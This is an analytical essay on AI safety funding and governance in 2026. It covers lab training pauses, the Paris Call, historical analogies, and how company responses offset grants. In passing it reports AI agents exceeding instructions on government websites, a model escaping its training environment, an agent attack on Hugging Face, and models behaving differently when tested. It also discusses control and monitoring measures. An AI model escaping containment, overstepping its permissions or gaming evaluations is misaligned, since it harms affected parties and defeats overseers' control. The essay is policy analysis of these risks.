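| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained internet access | Shortage of computing power, California's investigation |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its safety standard | White House meeting the next day |
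| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | Accidents in the summer, debate over new laws |

Accidents were clearly part of the cause at OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the two-week pause in the summer to attack and strengthen its own research environments. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

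The September pause is harder to interpret. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The company announced the pause on the 25th or 26th. If the pause began on the 20th, bad publicity about the government websites can't have caused it, though it may have led OpenAI to announce it.

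The pause also led to fixes. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes reduce exposure to the kind of accident that caused the pause. They would do less against a model that sabotaged its developer's work without the internet.

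Commercial interest may have made it easier for OpenAI to stop training. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears*, reports that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI could use chips freed from training to serve paying customers. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful to it.

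*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Thomas Beaumont, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the decision followed concerns from OpenAI's own researchers. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, linked the summer pause to how OpenAI's researchers would have reacted without one. Staff can enforce a norm better than most outsiders because they know what the company is doing and are hard to replace.

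Anthropic's delay of pretraining looks most like restraint by norm. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident or credible suspicion of one caused the delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic planned to use the time mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment.

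Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests earlier in the year, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. That experience could have raised its standards even if no new incident set off the training delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking for laws to bind the whole industry. A company that has already made a sacrifice argues for such laws more credibly, and it loses less if its rivals have to do the same.

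At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies. But Anthropic's delay began a month after OpenAI had ended its own pause. Meta had a similar accident with its agents that summer, so comparing what each company stopped, and for how long, would help separate the effect of accidents from that of norms. Companies currently publish this information only when they choose to.

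### Six weeks' delay, two or three days gained

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, estimates that Anthropic's decision to stop one part of its AI development for six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the effect is smaller than six weeks because the company's other research continued during the pause, and adds that the group thinks its estimate is slightly too low.

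Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic may give up a large part of its lead over OpenAI while the whole field slows by only a few days.

Lifland expects more from another Anthropic experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on better AI. If the company kept this up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 126-day delay is well short of the "extra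 year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

Two or three days would be worth very little if nobody used the six weeks. But if Anthropic secures its weights against theft before training starts, that protection lasts as long as the model exists. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay itself. Anyone evaluating the delay should therefore ask for evidence of what changed between November and January.

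### The Paris Call

The most recent attempt to write shared norms was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left Japan's Sakana AI off its list of companies.

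*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary took part in the talks. No Chinese company is listed as a signatory. Google, Meta and one Chinese developer all signed the pledge at Seoul, so the Paris Call covers less of frontier AI development than the pledge it builds on.

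Some of its terms go further than Seoul's. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's accidents happened. Signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise to give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without changing anything it does. The signers also agree to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing warnings about serious incidents would help. The stated consensus lists verification among the urgent priorities in the Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian version.

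The Call also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The lack of deadlines makes the Call harder to monitor and enforce. The Midas Project could report that xAI was late because xAI had named a month, but no watchdog can report that a signer of the Paris Call is late. Donors could still pay someone to ask each signer for a date and publish the answers.

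### Asilomar: scientists who stopped their own experiments

People who want AI companies to restrain themselves often cite the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all did. About 150 people then met for four days at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

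The meeting was cheap, at about $750,000 in today's money if we assume $5,000 per person. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation supported it. Scientists bore a larger burden, since they postponed work for months and later paid for secure laboratories.

The NIH turned the Asilomar conference's recommendations on recombinant DNA research into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. Paul Berg, one of the conference's organisers, credited it in a 2008 Nature essay with winning enough public trust for the research to go ahead. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety, left out biological weapons and wider social questions, and helped scientists avoid control by outsiders.

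Asilomar is a poor model for AI in one important respect. Most of the researchers depended on public grants, so the NIH could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules, and few had a product to sell. AI companies have private investors and billions of dollars in revenue. Berg warned that this kind of agreement comes too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

The biologists could also relax their rules later, because experiments under containment produced none of the feared diseases. Good behaviour under containment is weaker evidence for AI, because a model may detect a test and behave differently. Asilomar also did not bind people who worked in secret. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a hidden biological weapons programme that would use the new techniques.

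### Pugwash: keeping rivals in contact

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet at his home in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings continued for decades. Participants spoke for themselves but often advised their governments. In *From Dissent to Diplomacy* (2022), the historian Alison Kraft describes how a group of critics became an informal diplomatic channel. Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

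Its influence on particular treaties is harder to establish. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal secret nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty banned only the tests they could detect without inspections.

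Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet leaders at first saw such defences as harmless, since they would only protect people. American scientists argued at Pugwash from 1964 that each side would respond by building more missiles. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) how these contacts helped persuade Soviet scientists, who then pressed the case at home. The enormous cost of missile defence gave both governments another reason to agree, so the meetings probably hastened a change of mind that had other causes too.

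Governments owned the weapons that Pugwash discussed, but companies build frontier models, so scientists who advise a government today may have little influence over the people who decide on a training run. Treaty monitors could also use satellites to count missile sites. Satellites could locate a large data centre, but they could not show what it was training.

The long, inexpensive contact between experts on both sides is the part of Pugwash that transfers best to AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. But Pugwash took eight years to get from the first paper on missile defence to a treaty, and many AI forecasters expect dangerous systems sooner than that. Donors who want such contacts to matter in a crisis have to fund them well before any results are visible.

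## How the responses of companies and governments can cancel the effect

Companies and governments respond to safety work in ways that its funders don't intend. A company may cut its own safety budget because a charity is doing the same work, or release a model sooner because it passed an outside test. Such responses can cancel part of a grant's effect, and sometimes they leave risk higher than it would have been without the grant.

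### When outside money replaces a company's own

In the displacement argument, a company that cares only about profit still spends some money on safety, because accidents bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. It adds to its safety budget until another dollar there would earn no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a charity then pays for similar work, such as finding jailbreaks, the company's next dollar on that work earns less, because outsiders have already found the easiest jailbreaks. The company therefore moves money from safety to capability until another dollar would earn the same on either.

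If the outside work is a perfect substitute for the company's own, the total amount of work doesn't change. Suppose a company wants $50 million of jailbreak testing (these figures are invented). If a charity supplies $10 million of it free, the company pays for only $40 million. The charity increases the total only by what it spends beyond $50 million.

Outside work is rarely a perfect substitute, so displacement is usually partial. If the company cuts 70 cents for every dollar that outsiders spend, the displacement rate is 70 per cent, and $10 million of outside work leaves:

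net addition = $10 million × (1 − 0.7) = $3 million

This treats a dollar of the company's work as equal to a dollar of outside work. The company's dollar may be worth less if the company mainly wants to prevent embarrassing answers, or more because its staff have full access to its models.

| Effect of a company dollar on catastrophic risk, compared with an outside dollar | Value of the $7 million the company withdraws | Net value of the $10 million grant |
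|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $1.75 million | $8.25 million |
| The same | $7 million | $3 million |
| Double | $14 million | −$4 million |

The company can also spend the $7 million on capability, but the sum is too small to matter much in frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and $7 million is less than 0.01% of that.

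Nobody has measured the displacement rate for AI safety, and companies don't publish the budgets needed to estimate it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, offers Redwood Research as a counterexample. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like it "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because few companies would pay for a permanent team of outside critics. Even if he is right, OpenAI might have found another investigator after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

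Outside work can also make a company spend more. When government testers found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's safeguards, the company restructured the safeguards. The displacement rate in such cases is negative, because the company's engineers do work they would otherwise have skipped or done later.

Displacement has probably become a bigger problem since July. The Hugging Face attack gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, according to a September 2026 forum post, and OpenAI has since introduced its own costly monitoring. A grant to develop monitors for AI agents might have added a great deal in 2024, but today it competes with work that companies want for themselves.

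Governments can respond in the same way, by underfunding a testing institute because philanthropies already pay for tests. Berger expects the opposite, because he thinks philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the people it trained. But he also says that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and philanthropy can make that harder, as it did when Resolution recruited its leader from AISI.

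### Preventing the accidents that cause concern

Safety work that no company would have paid for can still add nothing in the long run if it prevents the accidents that make people care about safety. Visible failures worry companies, voters and governments, so they put more effort into safety. As that effort makes failures rarer, people worry less and the effort declines. The September argument compares this process to a thermostat because it keeps safety effort at the level that seems adequate given the failures people have seen. If a funder prevents small failures, others reduce their own effort, just as a thermostat turns the heating down when someone lights a fire in the room. The level that seems adequate may be far too low, especially if models behave well only when they detect a test.

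A grant that helps prevent accidents can reduce later spending on safety by more than the amount of the grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each public accident leads companies and governments to spend an extra $50 million on safety work, and that a $10 million grant has a one in four chance of preventing such an accident. The grant then reduces expected later spending by $12.5 million.

This argument implies that researchers should develop methods for controlling untrustworthy models now, but that companies should perhaps not use them until models could almost take over without them. While models are too weak to take over even if uncontrolled, accidents are survivable and might lead to strict laws or a treaty. Once models can take over, a failure might leave nobody in a position to learn from it.

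Events in 2026 support the first half of the thermostat argument. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI interrupted its training, California sued the company, and a state legislator introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53. The second half, that quiet periods make people careless, is untested because there has been no quiet period since July.

Even if both halves of the argument are right, holding back controls is a bad plan. Nobody can reliably tell when a model has become able to take over, and METR could not set an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Controls that have never run on real work probably have faults, which their builders would discover only when they needed the controls most. Letting accidents happen as a warning would also harm people who never agreed to it.

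Funders can avoid most of this dilemma by making failures public without letting them do damage. If a company catches an agent breaking out of a test and has to report it in detail, legislators are warned without anyone being hurt. A contained failure will probably alarm people less than a real attack, but contained failures are much more common. California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The warning-sign effect is therefore a reason to combine safety work with incident reporting and outside investigations, not a reason to do less safety work.

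### The climber and the chalk

A more radical argument says that safety work is harmful even if nobody learns from accidents. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

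1. AI safety will fail at some point. (They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't provide safety measures of this kind.

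The argument can hold even without the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and a failure in ten years would kill 10 million (both figures are invented). Safety work that prevents the early failure still raises the expected number of deaths if it leaves more than a one in 1,000 chance of the later one.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, for three reasons. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and off switches. Each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the one before, whereas destruction needs no precision. And if more powerful AI helped safety and harm equally, harm would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be.

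The analogy has a different weakness, because the climber's fall ends her climb, whereas AI companies carry on after an accident, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6 two months after the Hugging Face attack. If development continues, the large failure still follows the small early one. Withholding safety measures then helps only if the early failure makes people slow down or take more care, which is the assumption behind the thermostat.

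Cappelen and colleagues discuss this kind of reply as holism, the view that one should count the consequences of every fall and not just the first. They note that learning might even be a reason to use the chalk, since a climber who breaks her ankle may learn more than one who slips from four feet. The dispute therefore depends partly on how bad an AI accident has to be before governments act. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody but still led to a lawsuit and new bills, which suggests that people can learn something from small accidents.

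The argument is strongest against safety measures whose main effect is to let companies keep building more powerful models. It is weaker against two other approaches. Limits on computing power keep AI less powerful, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. Stronger defences in the rest of society reduce the damage from a failure, which weakens the second premise, though the philosophers think such mitigation also faces serious difficulties.

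### When safety work speeds up development

OpenAI's pauses show how safety work can speed up AI development. If outsiders had helped the company finish its new safeguards two weeks earlier, it might also have started its largest reinforcement learning run two weeks earlier. In that case, the training would have been safer, but there would have been less time to prepare for the result.

Capability spillover can also come from the research itself. If a safety team makes a model follow instructions more reliably, customers trust it with more work, and the company spends the extra revenue on chips and researchers. The company's staff also use the better model to build the next one, and both effects make dangerous abilities arrive sooner. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers worried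 about AI risk helped develop it, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Cappelen and colleagues quote a warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that safety and general capabilities are often "hard to disentangle".

Whether safety work is still worthwhile depends on how much it speeds up AI development. In Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety work cuts later danger by about 64 per cent. At that rate, a method that cut the danger from future models by 10 per cent would have no net benefit if it also brought those models forward by a little over five weeks. A single paper is unlikely to speed up the whole field by that much, but a method that made AI agents reliable enough to do most office work might.

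Displacement weakens this objection. Companies have strong reasons to look for any method that makes models much more useful, so an outside grant would bring such a method forward by only a few months. The funder then deserves little credit for the added safety or blame for the added capability. Spillover does the most harm when a commercially valuable idea comes from researchers whose work no company would have funded, because companies might otherwise have taken years to find it.

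Some safeguards also make models less useful. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked harmless programming requests more often, and monitoring uses computing power that could have served customers. A funder can therefore ask whether companies would pay to have each project's result or pay to avoid it.

### Tests that support a release

An evaluation can lead to a more dangerous decision without making the model itself more dangerous. If a company, customer or minister is unsure whether a new model is safe enough and it passes the evaluation, they may treat the pass as stronger evidence than it is and approve a release they would otherwise have stopped out of caution.

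The hypothetical model in the discussion of evaluations had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the company releases any model whose risk it puts below 5 per cent, it would hold this one back without a test. But if the model passes a test and the company wrongly assumes that the model could not recognise the test, the company will put the risk at about 1 per cent and release the model, although the true risk is about 9 per cent.

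Some evidence suggests that favourable tests help to get models released. Before the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 in June, CAISI tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI had called them "extraordinarily strong". AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so although the praise may have been accurate, the phrase could easily lead people to expect more protection than any current safeguard provides.

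This problem is worse if a company can veto the publication of unfavourable reviews, because readers will then see mostly favourable ones and may conclude that its models are safer than they are. Even a critical review can reassure people too much. For example, someone might hear only that METR, in its October review, agreed the risk was low.

Companies seldom delay a release because they have no test. In a competitive market, the alternative to a tested release is often an untested one, and in that case even a weak test can only help. Tests can also stop releases, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standard. False reassurance is therefore most dangerous where someone would otherwise have said no, such as a government with the power to block a model or a hospital choosing software. Testers can reduce it by stating how likely their test was to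 detect the danger, and by agreeing with the company beforehand which results would stop the release.

### Work that companies have no reason to do

Some work is much less exposed to these responses, most clearly research on treaty verification. A treaty to limit the training of powerful models would need ways for countries to check each other's compliance without learning military or commercial secrets. No AI company can sell such a method or use it to improve its models, so displacement and spillover should be close to zero. The work also does not hide accidents.

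*Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* recommends similar research, including how to enforce rules on computing power and how outsiders could verify an audit of a model without endangering the model's security. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies. Inspectors would look for security risks before a model is released, such as ways for it to escape its test environment. Companies have good commercial reasons not to let competitors inspect them, so a prize is more likely to change what they do.

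The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Work | Would companies pay for it anyway? | Does it hide warning signs? | Does it make models more useful? | Could it falsely reassure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing jailbreaks | Largely | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Monitoring agents inside companies | Largely, since July 2026 | Yes, unless companies report what they catch | Yes, if it lets agents do more | Yes |
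| Outside investigation of accidents | Rarely | No, it reveals them | Hardly | Slightly |
| Alignment research for much more capable models | Partly | Hardly | Sometimes | Slightly |
| Treaty verification | No | No | No | Yes, if a country can cheat unnoticed |

Advocacy for stricter laws also escapes most of these responses, although it can provoke opposing campaign money.

A project isn't necessarily the best use of money just because companies and governments are unlikely to cancel its effect. If 70 per cent of the money given to jailbreak testing displaces other spending on it, $10 million adds $3 million of useful work. If there is a 20 per cent chance that countries will sign a treaty, $10 million of verification research has the same expected value as $2 million of work that is certain to be used. (Both percentages are invented.) Verification research would be the better choice if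 a treaty could reduce the risk far more than better safeguards could, as supporters of the research believe.

### Money that depends on AI share prices

Most work that companies won't pay for needs philanthropy or government money, and philanthropy increasingly depends on the fortunes that AI companies create. Berger told Smith that these fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American giving, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger was using a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. The yearly figure assumes that donors spend a tenth of those assets each year. It covers giving to every cause, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety.

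Of the two companies, only Anthropic has listed its shares. It sold them at $83 on 18 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the price opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had also cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after they showed less interest than it had hoped.

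Little of Anthropic's charitable money has moved yet:

| Source | Estimated value | What could delay or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring |
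| Pledge by the seven founders to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; shares locked for up to a year |

Without the founders' pledge, Canelakes puts the total at about $144 billion on 23 November, $12 billion less than four days earlier. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes this total by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all philanthropic funders together expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

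Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI companies now depends on those companies' market value. Redwood, for example, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving before it helped investigate OpenAI. If a serious accident or a strict new law made AI shares collapse, funding for investigators could shrink just when governments needed them most. The fall in share prices might also slow AI development, which would offset part of the loss.

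Dependence can also affect what funders support. A donor who holds Anthropic shares loses money if a campaign for strict limits on AI succeeds. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees could shape safety funding without planning to, because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. It also acknowledges that they hold diverse views, that some criticise their employer, and that growing government funding is a counterweight. The worry is plausible, but most of these donors have not given yet, so nobody can check it against their grants.

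Funders and evaluators have adopted different rules to protect their independence. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and it now gives any shares it receives directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which will gain if the shares rise but has no say in AI policy. Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit last year, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it also funds work on AI.

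These measures don't cover new donors. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the main routes for AI wealth into philanthropy. Berger denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation", but if a large share of its new money came from Anthropic's staff, Coefficient would still have a reason to avoid offending them.

Astralis Foundation has a stricter rule and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Manifund notes that it has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. METR has tightened its policy. An earlier fundraising note in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* said METR would consider gifts from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only up to half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* says the organization can no longer accept donations from employees of frontier companies or at their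 direction. METR still uses model access and computing credit from the companies, which it could hardly do without.

Such rules will cost more as AI fortunes make up a larger share of philanthropy, and they will be harder to apply when employees give through funds that pool many people's money. Governments can fund evaluators from taxes rather than AI shares, but a government that hopes to attract AI companies has its own reasons to be lenient with them. A foundation can reduce its dependence on AI shares by selling them soon after it receives them and by committing several years of funding to evaluators in advance. It would miss any later rise in the share price, but its grantees could publish a damaging report without risking next year's budget.
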